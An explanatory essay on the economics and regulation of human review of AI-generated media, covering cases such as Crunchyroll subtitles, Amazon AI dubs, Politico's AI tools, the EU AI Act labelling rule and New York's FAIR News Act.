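Monitored release suits this task better than unchecked release. One person paid £20 an hour to watch five two-hour matches at once, and able to take over a camera, would cost £8 a match. They would react too late to prevent the first few seconds of a fault but would prevent most of the rest.

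### Subtitles and dubs that looked routine

Two anime streaming services found in 2025 that their audiences didn't see translating a programme from Japanese into German or English as just another conversion task, though it can look like one.

In July, viewers of *Necronomico and the Cosmic Horror Show* on the anime service Crunchyroll noticed a German subtitle that began "ChatGPT said". Viewers also complained about clumsy lines in the English subtitles. Crunchyroll blamed an outside supplier, which it said had broken their agreement by using AI.

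Whoever let the subtitles through misjudged how much errors in them would matter. A reporter with a faulty transcript can check it against a recording they understand, but most people who turn on German subtitles for a Japanese programme don't understand Japanese. They can spot a stray "ChatGPT said", but a fluent mistranslation will mislead them.

Two stray words in an episode with 3,000 words of subtitles would barely change its accuracy score. They damaged Crunchyroll because they were evidence that no German speaker had read the file carefully before release. A contract that forbids AI is no substitute for that reading, because the streaming service can't tell from the contract whether the supplier complied.

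Late that year, Amazon's Prime Video added AI-generated English dubs to several anime titles, including *Banana Fish* and *No Game, No Life Zero*. Viewers shared clips of flat voices in emotional scenes, and voice actors objected. Amazon removed the English dubs within days.

Amazon misjudged how much harm a mistake could do. The experiment looked safe because the dubs were optional and labelled as AI, viewers could still choose the Japanese soundtrack with subtitles, and Amazon could withdraw the new audio at any time. But much of the harm didn't depend on how many people chose the dub, because a short clip could annoy fans who had never played it. Withdrawing the audio couldn't remove those clips or reassure actors who now had reason to think Amazon wanted to replace them.

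Amazon also could not always argue that a poor dub was better than none, because *No Game, No Life Zero* already had an English dub with human actors. *Banana Fish* had no English dub, but fans who had waited years for one could reasonably fear that the synthetic version would be the only one they got.

Listening to the dubs before release would have cost very little. *Banana Fish* has 24 episodes of roughly 24 minutes, so one person could hear all of it in under ten hours, for about £200 at £20 an hour. Repairs would have been far more expensive, since fixing a lifeless performance often means hiring an actor. The useful result of the check would have been a decision not to release the dub.

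### Which tasks can go unchecked

The ratings below are judgements based on the cases above, and assume the ordinary use of each task.

| Task | Error tolerance | Cost of a mistake | Ability to undo | Suitable release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript or tags for internal search | High | Low | Good | Unchecked |
| Loudness adjustment | Medium | Low | Good | Unchecked, with automatic measurement |
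| Format conversion | Medium | Low | Good | Unchecked, with automatic file tests |
| Resizing an ordinary clip | Medium | Low | Good online | Unchecked |
| Resizing a chart or advertisement | Low | Medium to high | Good online, if someone notices | Check before release |
| Audio version of an edited article | Medium | Low | Good | Unchecked |
| Rotoscoping | High at that stage | Low | Good until the shot is finished | Unchecked at that stage, because artists review the shot later |
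| Automated camera at a small match | Medium | Low to medium | Poor while live | Monitored |
| Template earnings story, small company | Low | Usually low | Partial, because customers have copies | Unchecked, with automatic holds and regular samples |
| Template earnings story, major company | Low | High | Partial | Check before release, at least when figures are unusual |
| Earnings story by a language model | Low | Medium to high | Partial | Check before release |
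| Subtitles for a streamed programme | Low | Medium | Good, but early viewers see the errors | Check before release |
| Dub for a streamed drama | Low | High | Audio good, reputation poor | Check before release |
| Quotation from an automatic transcript | Almost none | High | Poor once others repeat it | Check against the recording |

The first and last rows can apply to the same file. Suppose a transcript gets 98% of words right, which is excellent for finding a passage. If the errors are independent, about one 20-word quotation in three would contain an error (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%), and that error might be a missing "not". The reporter therefore has to listen to the passage before quoting it, which takes less than a minute because the transcript gives the time code.

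A task can also come to need a human check even though the software and its output haven't changed. For years, AP might reasonably publish three-paragraph stories about a small manufacturer without an editor reading them. If a rival then makes a takeover bid, investors will study every figure the company reports, so an editor should read the next story before it goes out.

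## How time and cost push checks out of production

An editor needs about as long to check a story written by software as one written by a reporter, but the check looks much more expensive next to a cheap draft. Suppose, for illustration, that a reporter's draft costs £100, software produces the same draft for £1, and the editor's time to check either one costs £15. Switching to software raises the cost of the check from 15% of the cost of the draft to 15 times the cost of the draft.

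| | Reporter's draft | Software's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | £100 | £1 |
| Check | £15 | £15 |
| Check as a share of the total | 13% | 94% |
| Checked stories for £11,500 | 100 | about 719 |
| Unchecked stories for £11,500 | 115 | 11,500 |

Dropping the check on a reporter's draft cuts the cost of a story by only 13%, which isn't enough for a manager who has to cut it by a fifth. When software writes the draft, the check is the only cost large enough to provide that saving. Dropping it lets the same budget produce 16 times as many stories, compared with 15% more when reporters wrote the drafts.

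A cheaper draft doesn't reduce the risk, though, and the draft's price isn't part of the formula for whether a check is worth its cost, c < pd(L − r). With the 2% error rate, 70% catch rate and £2 repair used earlier, a £15 check pays for itself when a published error costs more than about £1,073. This threshold is the same for human and AI drafts unless their error rates differ.

Cheap drafts also make it profitable to publish stories that nobody would have paid a reporter to write. Suppose such a story earns £10 from advertising and an error in it costs £2,000. Counting the costs to everyone, the story loses £31 on average if nobody checks it and £18 if an editor does, so it would be better not to publish it. But if the publisher bears only a tenth of the cost of an error, it makes £5 on the unchecked story and loses about £7 on the checked one.

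### Minutes per story

On 8 October 2026 the business news site Quartz published at least 52 stories under one byline, on subjects ranging from dog breeds to cybersecurity. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, put the total at around 20,000 words a day, or about 385 words a story. If one person produced them all in eight hours, each took just over nine minutes on average.

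Nine minutes is plenty of time to read 385 words but very little time to choose a subject, get a draft from the software and compare every name and figure with the source. Quartz says there is always human editorial oversight, and other, uncredited people may well look at the stories. But unless several of them do, most stories can't be getting more than a quick read.

Under its previous owner, G/O Media, Quartz spent months publishing AI-generated articles that seem to have been only summaries of company earnings. It then expanded to subjects such as a legal settlement with the Sackler family, and published 22 AI-generated articles in one day, Aftermath reported. An editor can check an earnings summary against the numbers in one document. A story about a legal settlement takes longer to check and can do more harm if it is wrong, so it would need more checking time than an earnings summary.

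Tomorrow's Publisher, a small automated trade site about the media industry, has one person who spends 30 minutes a day producing two to eight stories, according to News Machines' *How HBM Advisory Publishes an Automated Media Industry Website and Newsletter*. That is between four and 15 minutes a story, about the same as at Quartz.

In *Three lessons IO's Editor-in-Chief learned from her AI colleague*, Vels (2026), who edits the Dutch technology site IO+, describes asking the site's AI assistant for a list of five European startups for a quick story. She was almost ready to publish it when she looked up the companies and found that two were American and one was Israeli. Looking up five companies might take ten minutes, which is more than the average Quartz story would get in total.

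### Brown Brothers Media

Brown Brothers Media bought established sites on subjects such as space travel, vegan food and business, and filled them with AI-generated articles. Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, counted many thousands of these articles a month. Former insiders told them that the company had fired a large share of its writers as it adopted generative AI. By the time of the investigation it had about a dozen staff, including the three brothers who founded it, according to a Romanian translation of the report, Ziua News' *Trei frați au construit un imperiu media bazat pe AI* (2026).

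In April 2026 one of its sites, Space Daily, published an article that began with a sentence left over from the software: "Now I have all the verified sources I need." Tobitt lists the case among other newsroom failures. It seems unlikely that anyone read the first line before publication.

The number of articles doesn't fully explain this. If the company published 10,000 a month and its dozen staff did nothing but check them, they would have had more than 11 minutes for each. They also had dozens of sites to run, so they couldn't have verified everything, but they could have spent ten seconds looking at the top of each article. That would have taken about 28 hours a month, less than a fifth of one person's time.

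The company told Futurism that human editors are now responsible for reviewing and approving articles before publication. It also admitted that before May it had used bylines that did not belong to real people. The Space Daily article came out before that change, so it doesn't show that the company is breaking its new policy. But Dupré and Christian found that the sites still seemed to be publishing wholly AI-generated articles, including personal essays credited to an "editorial team".

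This kind of publishing also makes checking harder for other publishers to afford. Most of the company's readers seem to have come from Google, and its articles often ranked at the top of Google News. A reader who clicks on one of them may not click on a checked story, so publishers that check their stories earn less for the same work.

Google appeared to take no lasting action until after the investigation came out. Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that the company had stopped publishing by the end of September, at least for the time being. Losing readers could do far more harm than any single error to a publisher that depends on one source for them, so a search company may influence how much such publishers check more than readers' complaints do.

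### Podcasts at a dollar an episode

In 2025 the startup Inception Point AI was releasing 3,000 podcast episodes a week with eight employees. Each episode took about an hour to generate, cost $1 and made a profit if 20 people listened, according to Semafor's *AI podcast company releases 3,000 episodes a week* (2025). The company chose subjects it thought the software could handle, so that people didn't have to review every episode. It used several language models to cross-check the content. People listened before release only to episodes on what the company called hard news and hard politics, such as those on the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk (TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week*).

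A reporter for Indicator, a publication about digital deception, listened to 19 of the company's episodes, 202 minutes in all. They contained startling groans, randomly repeated words and sentences that made no sense. Anyone who played them would have heard these faults, but comparing scripts with other language models can't reveal a groan in the audio.

The average episode lasted nearly 11 minutes, so listening to 3,000 episodes would take about 530 hours a week, the work of more than 13 full-time employees. The company's whole staff could have spent only a little over six minutes on each episode.

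Hiring people to review each episode would also have turned the average episode's profit into a loss. If a $1 episode breaks even at 20 listeners, each listener brings in about 5 cents. A reviewer paid $20 an hour would add about $3.50 to the cost of an episode and raise the break-even point to about 91 listeners. TheWrap reported 12 million downloads and at least 175,000 episodes, or about 69 downloads each, which is enough to break even without a reviewer but not with one.

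A reviewer who listened at double speed would lower the break-even point to about 55, which the average episode could reach. But a few popular episodes probably account for a large share of the downloads, so most episodes would still fall short.

The company was sensible to review hard news, because an error there can do a lot of damage. But limiting review to hard news was odd, because the company also made celebrity gossip and a biography series about the magazine editor Anna Wintour. A false claim about a living person can be expensive even if it isn't called news, while a wrong pollen count will usually do much less harm.

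The business has since shrunk. In September 2026 its network had 300 active shows and was no longer trying to make money from them, according to Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026). Indicator had counted 4,749 a year earlier. The chief executive, Jeanine Wright, said some of the publicity had been a strategy to get attention, but denied that the catalogue was a stunt. The company, now called Liquid Studios, says it "transforms existing content". The claims about profits may therefore have been too optimistic, and even unchecked episodes may not have made money.

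### A thousand versions of an advertisement

Advertising agencies are also being asked to produce more material. Aaron Edwards, who runs the agency The Charles Group, told Marketing Brew about a client who asked for 300 pieces of creative material on one concept. Once his team had planned for four types of customer and five new concepts for each, the job needed 1,000 pieces. Meta's system for selecting advertisements encourages this volume because it favours a wide range of material that it can match to different people.

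If checking one advertisement takes three minutes, checking 300 takes 15 hours and checking 1,000 takes 50. If 1% contain an error, there are three faulty advertisements in the smaller batch and ten in the larger. The agency may also have to check for changes that Meta's tools make later.

Checking the shared parts once, as editors can with a template, won't work as well here. Edwards said that several completely different concepts do better than many small variations, and different concepts share fewer parts.

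The agency uses AI to help with wording, but most of its clients worry about the legal risks of undisclosed AI images. So people stay involved in making the pictures, even though software could produce 1,000 of them very cheaply.

### The Washington Post's podcasts

A company can also test its software thoroughly and release it despite poor results. Before the Washington Post introduced its personalised AI podcasts in December 2025, its staff graded sample scripts as pass or fail. Tani (2025) reported in *‘Iterate through’* that more than two-thirds failed to meet the paper's standards. The failure rate was between 68% and 84% over three rounds of testing, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*.

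Those figures overstate how many scripts were bad, because the Post told testers to fail any script they were unsure about. But even if half of the failures in the best round were only doubtful, about a third of the scripts would still have been unfit to publish. Each subscriber would get a separate podcast, so the test was the last point at which a person could have stopped those scripts.

The Post defended the release as a beta, an early version that a company improves while people use it, and said that products go through research, design and prototyping first. Betas are normal in software development, and listeners do find problems that testers miss. But the Post already knew about the most important problem, and listeners can't easily recognise an invented quotation.

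Jonathan Soma, who teaches data journalism at Columbia University, told TheWrap that technology companies can accept being right nine times out of ten, but a newspaper depends on its integrity (TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*). The Post's scripts were right far less often than nine times out of ten.

Competition may explain the hurry. The Post had introduced several other products that year, including an AI tool that answers readers' questions and a news aggregator, and technology companies were releasing similar audio features, according to Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*. A delayed product earns nothing and may lose its audience to a rival. Managers can easily see these losses, while much of the harm from a bad script falls on the person it misquotes.

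### Smaller staffs and budgets

Business Insider laid off 21% of its workforce in May 2025, and its chief executive, Barbara Peng, told the remaining staff that the company was "fully embracing AI", 404 Media reported. The site later ran a month-long pilot in which AI produced stories under the byline Business Insider AI News Desk. Their subjects included politics, the Powerball lottery jackpot and the deaths of chief executives.

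Human editors oversaw these stories, so the newsroom kept its checks. Some of the subjects are also quick to check. An editor can compare a jackpot with the lottery's website in seconds and confirm a death with the company almost as fast. Confirming a death is well worth the time because a premature obituary could move a company's share price.

Such checks can weaken when fewer people have more to do. Rushed editors catch fewer errors, even if the newsroom still requires someone to approve every story. The layoffs don't prove that this happened at Business Insider. Editor-in-chief Jamie Heller described the AI desk as a way to cover stories that wouldn't gain much from more reporting.

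Some film-makers fear similar pressure to cut costs. In *PrevizWhiz* (2026), Hu, Brudy and colleagues asked ten film-makers and animation specialists to try a tool that turns rough 3D scenes into polished video previews, which directors use to plan shots. One participant feared that clients who knew about AI would see that one or two people could do the work and ask for a lower price. Another, who worked in larger teams, worried that relying entirely on AI would save money by eliminating everyone else's job.

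Suppose a preview costs £8,000 to build and £2,000 to review and revise. If AI cuts the building cost to £1,000, the job should cost £3,000. A client who has heard only that AI makes previews for £1,000 may offer £1,500, which leaves £500 for review and revision. That work may even cost more than before, because the participant who feared budget cuts also said that the AI's output was hard to control and took time to refine.

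These worries come from two people in a small study that didn't measure budgets. One of them also liked the tool and thought that even a 10% saving would make it worth using. But a polished preview could easily make the problem worse, since a client may assume that work that looks finished needs little more attention.

Faster production can also put pressure on reviews by making them a larger share of the schedule. Generative AI finished a shot of a collapsing building for Netflix ten times faster than usual. If a shot like that normally takes ten days to make and one day to review, the review takes 9% of the time. If making it takes only one day, the review takes half. A producer who is late for a release date will notice that review day much more. Netflix's approval rules give the review some protection, because they apply however quickly the supplier worked.

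### Spending the savings on better work

Savings on drafts could also pay for more checking. In the example at the start of this section, a publisher that saves £99 on a draft could triple its spending on editing to £45 and still spend £46 on the story, 60% less than before. With three times as long, an editor could trace each quotation to its source as well as read the draft. This depends on whether the publisher spends the savings on checking or uses them to publish more stories, lower its prices or cut its costs.

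Cleveland.com and its newspaper, The Plain Dealer, say they have put some of the time they save with AI into reporting. Reporters there file notes, software drafts the article, and staff review it. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the system, told Columbia Journalism Review that reporters produce as many stories a week as before and have gained an extra day for reporting in the field.

The Ohio newspaper's newsroom has shrunk from some 400 people in the late 1990s to 71, according to The Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human*. Most of that decline must have come before generative AI, and the editor, Chris Quinn, argues that the technology is helping the paper keep its remaining staff. A newspaper in that position may realistically have to choose between an AI-assisted story and no story. Atassi and Quinn have reason to describe the experiment favourably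 because they run it, and some staff told the same reporters that it had caused consternation.

Christian Broughton, chief executive of The Independent, said that editors who use its AI tools are "six times more economically productive" than those who don't, and that automating jobs such as tagging had freed resources for long investigations (Press Gazette's *AI in the newsroom at Reuters, Reach, Independent and Metropolis*). He also said that human editors always oversee the tools. If "productive" means six times as many stories in the same hours, editors have a sixth of the time for each one, though they may have as much time as before if it means that each story earns more.

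Some useful work would never get done if people had to be paid to do it. At the same event, David Higgerson of the publisher Reach described giving an AI tool a 35-page planning document about replacing a mill with industrial units. A line on page 33 mentioned demolishing a local café, and the tool put it at the top of a draft story. Few local reporters have time to read every planning document that far. An editor can check the result quickly by reading that one line.

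One participant in the film study, who worked on short, low-budget productions, made the same argument about drama. He said AI let small teams make things they otherwise couldn't. Wright, of Inception Point, said cheap production allowed podcasts in genres that "were never commercially viable before".

This is a good argument for automating a task, but a weaker one for leaving the output unchecked. An unchecked report of a small football match can be better than no report, but a false story about a named person is worse than no story. When a story is too risky to publish unchecked, its cost includes the check, and a publisher that can't pay for the check can't afford the story.

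### What managers say about review

Managers seem to value human review highly when asked about it. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. It randomly assigned each firm to imagine needing extra capacity either for standardised tasks, such as maintaining data, or for tasks requiring judgement, then asked how important it would be for a person to review the AI's results critically.

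On a scale from 1 to 5, managers rated the importance of review at an average of 4.32 for standardised tasks and about 0.15 higher for complex ones. The difference may be small partly because the first score was close to the maximum. Managers at firms that used more kinds of AI also rated review as slightly more important, so familiarity with the tools doesn't seem to have made them dismissive of it.

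This is very different from releasing 3,000 podcasts a week and listening to a handful. But only 80 of the firms provided media services, so most of the managers who answered the survey do not run news sites or podcast networks. The question was also hypothetical, and a manager can rate review as very important without giving anything up. It would have been more revealing to ask how much they would pay for review, or how many fewer items they would accept in return. Quartz and Brown Brothers Media also say that people oversee their articles.

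The managers' hiring plans make it less clear who would review AI's work. Rost and Stephany had predicted that AI would lead firms to hire more experienced staff, partly because someone has to judge its output. Among managers whose firms needed such staff, about 65% expected AI to make no difference to hiring them over the next two years, but 25% expected to hire fewer and only 10% expected to hire more. For entry-level staff, 31% expected to hire fewer, and it is in those jobs that people have usually learned the work well enough to notice others' mistakes.

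## Laws and contracts that require a person to review

Managers who call human review important can still drop it when money is short, and readers will rarely find out. Some lawmakers and unions have therefore tried to make it harder or less attractive to release AI work that no one has checked. The broadest rule is in the European Union's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required publishers to label some AI-written texts unless a person has reviewed them.

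### The European Union's labelling rule

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act covers text that AI has written or changed and that someone publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The publisher must disclose the use of AI unless the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The Act doesn't require anyone to check anything. A news site can legally publish 10,000 articles a month that nobody has read, as long as each one has a clear label. Readers must see the label when they first open the article, so a line in the terms of use isn't enough.

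In effect, the rule puts a price on unchecked release. If a label costs the publisher k per item in lost readers, a check is worth its cost when

c < pd(L − r) + k

For the summaries of company results in the earlier example, a £3 check prevents about £2.07 of loss, so it isn't worthwhile by itself. Checking becomes cheaper than labelling if the label costs more than 93p per summary. But a thorough check might cost £15, and then the label would have to cost more than £12.93 for checking to be cheaper.

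AI labels probably hurt the outlets that use them. Straight Arrow News' *New York wants cigarette-style labels on AI-generated fake news* cites a Gallup survey in which more than a third of respondents said they would trust information less if an outlet disclosed that AI had helped write it, while 7% said they would trust it more. Survey answers may not match what people choose to read, so nobody can yet reliably estimate how much a label hurts an outlet.

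The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain which texts the rule covers. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the authorities that enforce it will probably follow them. The Commission's examples include:

| Text written or changed by AI | Label needed if nobody reviews it? |
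|---|---|
| Summary on a newspaper's website of an article about a town council decision | Yes |
| Lifestyle article comparing diets for people with a disease | Yes |
| Listed company's report for investors | Yes |
| Weather institute's storm warning on social media | Yes |
| Fantasy novel | No |
| Product description with no claims about matters such as health or safety | No |
| Chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see | No |
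| Consultant's advice to one client | No |

The Commission defines public interest broadly enough to include most news. An automated story about a large company's earnings would almost certainly qualify, while a report on an amateur football match might not. A template program like Wordsmith may not count as an AI system.

The chatbot example leaves a large gap in the rule. Apple's summaries of news alerts each appear on one person's phone, so Apple could argue that it doesn't publish them in the Act's sense. The comparison with a chatbot is imperfect because the phone's owner hasn't asked a question. Still, the rule may not cover text like the false alert about Luigi Mangione, even though many people could have received similar alerts at the same time.

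The exception for reviewed text doesn't apply to deepfakes, which include AI-made pictures and recordings that could pass for genuine ones of real people, places or events. A publisher has to disclose these even if an editor has examined every frame, though the duty is lighter for artistic and fictional works. The AI-generated dam failure in the flood documentary could therefore need a disclosure, however carefully the director checked it.

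### What counts as a review

The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. That person must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power in practice.

A spelling check therefore doesn't count as review, nor does a written policy that promises human oversight. Cursory approval doesn't count either, because the reviewer hasn't engaged with the content. Reading a draft for style and finding that it sounds plausible isn't enough, and an editor who knows nothing about the subject may be unable to meet the standard.

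Automated checks don't count either, however good they are. In one of the Commission's examples, a second AI system reviews and edits AI-written articles before a person corrects their grammar, and the publisher still has to label them. This makes sense if the exception is meant to make a person answerable for the text, but a program that compares every figure with a data feed may catch more wrong numbers than a tired editor does.

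It is less clear what happens when editors read only a sample. Suppose they read one automated earnings story in 20 and can stop the rest if they find a fault. They haven't reviewed the other 19, but they might claim editorial control over the whole batch, especially as the Commission lets media companies rely on their existing editorial processes. That claim looks weak if a language model wrote the stories, because it can write one correctly and invent a detail in the next.

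If AI makes a substantive change after an editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies. For example, if an editor approves an 800-word article and software then cuts it to five bullet points for phone readers, the publisher must have a person review the bullet points or label them as AI-generated. This part of the guidelines is especially useful because a shortened version can lose a "not" or a qualification.

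The publisher should make it easy to identify and contact whoever holds editorial responsibility, which could be an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company.

Responsibility may still be hard to place when a publisher buys finished material. The Commission doesn't apply the duty to companies that only distribute AI content made by others, such as hosting services, online platforms and broadcasters. A newspaper in the position of the *Chicago Sun-Times* might argue that the supplier of its reading list should have labelled it. That argument might fail because the newspaper chose to print the section under its own name, but each side could once again assume that the other had done the work.

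### Fines and the code of practice

The authorities can fine a company that breaks the rule up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The authorities have to consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate.

Publishers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, to help show that they comply. If a publisher signs and the Commission judges the code adequate, regulators will focus on whether the publisher follows it, and may take the publisher's commitments into account when setting a fine. Publishers that don't sign can comply in other ways, but they can expect to have to explain their methods and answer more requests for information. The code is probably most useful to companies outside the news business, which may have no editorial standards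 of their own to cite.

The rule can also apply to publishers outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will read their work. An American news site that directs its articles at European readers can't avoid the label just because its editors and servers are in Ohio.

### New York's FAIR News Act

New York's legislature passed a labelling rule in June 2026, but the original proposal was much stricter. In February, state senator Patricia Fahy and assembly member Nily Rozic proposed requiring a human employee with editorial control to review all AI-created news content before publication, according to the New York State Senate's *Fahy, Rozic Introduce NY FAIR NEWS Act to Protect Journalists* (2026). Lawmakers dropped that requirement before the final vote. They also dropped safeguards for journalists' sources and a duty to tell staff about new AI tools, according to the Ethics and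 Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026).

The final text of the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) keeps only the labelling requirement. News media must put a conspicuous notice at the top of any content that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created", and audio must start with a spoken notice. The state's attorney general could ask a court to stop further violations, and the court could impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

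The New York bill exempts content that is eligible for copyright registration, which depends on human authorship. If an editor spends an hour verifying an AI-written article and finds nothing to change, the publisher can leave off the label in the EU but would probably need one in New York, because checking facts doesn't make the editor an author. If another editor rewrote half of the article without checking any of it, the article could become eligible for copyright and no longer need a label in New York, even if it still contained false claims.

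Fahy argues that readers have a right to know when AI wrote what they are reading. An example came two days after she announced the bill, when a site called National Today reported, in an apparently AI-generated article, that the bill had already passed and taken effect, according to Straight Arrow News. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, the largest American journalists' union, adds that newsrooms can change their own AI guidelines whenever they like and nobody can enforce them.

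The main objection is that the government would be telling the press what to print. In *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, Calvert (2026) expects courts to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. The US Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects editorial judgement about what goes into a newspaper. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that requiring a label for only one technology forces a newsroom to take a position in a public controversy. He also fears that officials with the power to stop publication could use it against coverage they dislike.

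Publishers also have more practical objections. Diane Kennedy, president of the New York News Publishers Association, points out that an accurate AI-written story would carry the same warning as a false one. Nobody knows how much AI help counts as "substantial". The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) argues that editors would respond by labelling everything or giving up AI, and that small newsrooms would suffer most because they can't pay for legal advice.

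The objection about vagueness seems right. An editor could easily tell that an unedited chatbot article needs a label, but would have to guess about a draft that software wrote from a reporter's notes and a colleague then revised. The free-speech objection is also serious, but it applies less strongly to a label than to the original bill, which would have let the state decide whether a newsroom had reviewed its own stories properly.

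Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the bill. She had not acted on it by 1 October and doesn't seem to have announced a decision since. On 20 November she vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users that their output might be inaccurate. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that she supported guardrails but thought this bill was inflexible and open to constitutional challenge, partly because it would have covered artistic work. Legislators had passed it almost unanimously, so their strong support for the FAIR News Act doesn't guarantee her signature. She has, however, signed a law requiring advertisers to label AI-generated performers.

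### Copyright and studio approval

The copyright rule behind New York's exemption also affects film and other creative work. A work generated entirely by AI gets no copyright in the United States because it has no human author. According to Calvert, the US Copyright Office still allows copyright for a larger work that includes AI-generated material or was made with AI as a tool.

The flood documentary would therefore keep its copyright even with a generated shot of the dam, though other film-makers could probably copy that shot alone. That risk matters little for an advertisement that runs for two weeks, but a great deal for a cartoon character that a studio hopes to license for 20 years. If exclusive rights to the character are worth £1 million, paying a designer £20,000 to create it is worthwhile when doing so raises the chance of protection by more than two percentage points.

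Copyright gives studios a reason to involve people in making a work, which is different from having them check it. A producer who watches an entirely AI-generated film and approves it unchanged has reviewed it but probably hasn't added any authorship. A film can also have large creative contributions from a writer and a designer even if nobody has read its automatic subtitles.

Netflix's guidance for its production partners has a similar limit, because none of the five conditions that determine whether a partner may need approval concerns accuracy. A partner could get approval to generate a shot of a real town without anyone comparing the shot with the town, so a person still has to check the result.

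### The Politico arbitration

Journalists at the American political news site Politico won a stronger rule through their union contract. The PEN Guild, which represents staff at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, ratified its first contract in 2024. The contract required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect people's jobs or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering also had to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

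One of the two tools in dispute, Live Summaries, produced running coverage of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and that year's vice-presidential debate. Politico displayed this coverage near the top of its homepage without human editing. According to the NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025), one summary misattributed political actions and used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide barred.

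The second tool, Capitol AI Report-Builder, went live in March 2025. It let subscribers to Politico's professional service generate policy reports of about 500 words, with headlines and citations to journalists' articles. Some reports stated that *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, was still law. Others contained made-up lobbying causes for groups that didn't exist.

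The union began filing grievances in August 2024, and the case reached a hearing on 11 July 2025. Asked whether he would publish some of the faulty reports as articles, Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, said no, because the information "does not reflect reality". *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) takes the quote from Nieman Lab's account of the transcript. But Schatz argued that the newsroom's standards didn't apply because product and engineering staff had built the tool and editorial staff didn't review its output, which put it "outside the newsroom". MediaPost's *AI Fail Politico Tool Generates Factual Errors* quotes him making the argument that a report wasn't an article.

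This defence is partly reasonable, because a research tool can contain more errors than an article and still serve its purpose if its users know to open the sources it cites. But the reports carried Politico's brand, and subscribers were paying for Politico's expertise. Schatz also argued that the editorial standards shouldn't apply because editors didn't review the reports. On that reasoning, a company could escape any promise of human oversight by keeping its editors away from the product.

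The arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025 that Politico had launched both tools without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). He wrote that AI was clearly better if the goal was speed, but that AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* quotes him calling some of the report tool's material "erroneous and even absurd". The fullest account of the ruling comes from the union that won, which had little reason to emphasize any points where he agreed with management.

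After months of further talks in 2026, Politico agreed to shut down the report tool and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The contract didn't lead to editors checking either product. It is hard to see how editors could have checked the tool's reports, because each one is different and subscribers expect it within moments. Requiring human review effectively bans products like this, which may be the right result when the errors are this bad.

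Under European law, Politico could have kept Live Summaries on its homepage by labelling them as AI-generated. The report tool might not have needed a label, because only the subscriber who requested a report could see it.

### Why unions want review rules in contracts

Few American newsrooms have a contract like Politico's. By February 2026, 57 of the NewsGuild's 283 contracts with US news organisations mentioned AI, according to WTOP News' *Growing more complex by the day* (2026), and some of those 57 may not require human review.

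The non-profit newsroom ProPublica has a policy that requires journalists to review any work done with AI and tell readers about it. Its union agrees with the principles but wants them in the contract, and Scott reports in *ProPublica journalists go on strike partly over use of AI* that the disagreement contributed to a strike. The contract's wording might be almost the same as the policy's, but management could not change it alone, and the union could take any breach to an arbitrator.

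ProPublica's spokesman Tyson Evans, quoted by WTOP News, argued against using a multi-year contract to "freeze editorial decisions". He has a point, because software that needs a check on every item this year may need only regular samples in three years. A contract that requires someone to read everything would then waste time that reporters could spend on harder stories. A contract could instead let both sides relax the check after an agreed number of clean audits.

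The dispute at the newspaper publisher McClatchy is about whose name goes on AI-generated text. McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent uses Anthropic's model Claude to turn reporters' articles into new versions of different lengths. Straight Arrow News' *A major newspaper chain is pivoting to AI-created articles* (2026) reports that the *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania gave these versions a generic AI byline until February 2026, when it began to put reporters' names on them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* reports that McClatchy intends to use reporters' bylines on AI-generated content wherever a union contract doesn't forbid it.

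A byline gives the reporter a strong reason to read the new version, because any mistake will look like theirs. The byline protects readers only if the reporter has time to read the new version and can stop it from going out. Otherwise the reporter takes the blame for mistakes they had no chance to prevent. All seven reporters at the *Centre Daily Times* have since sought union recognition, partly to get more control over their bylines.

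### Real checks and signatures

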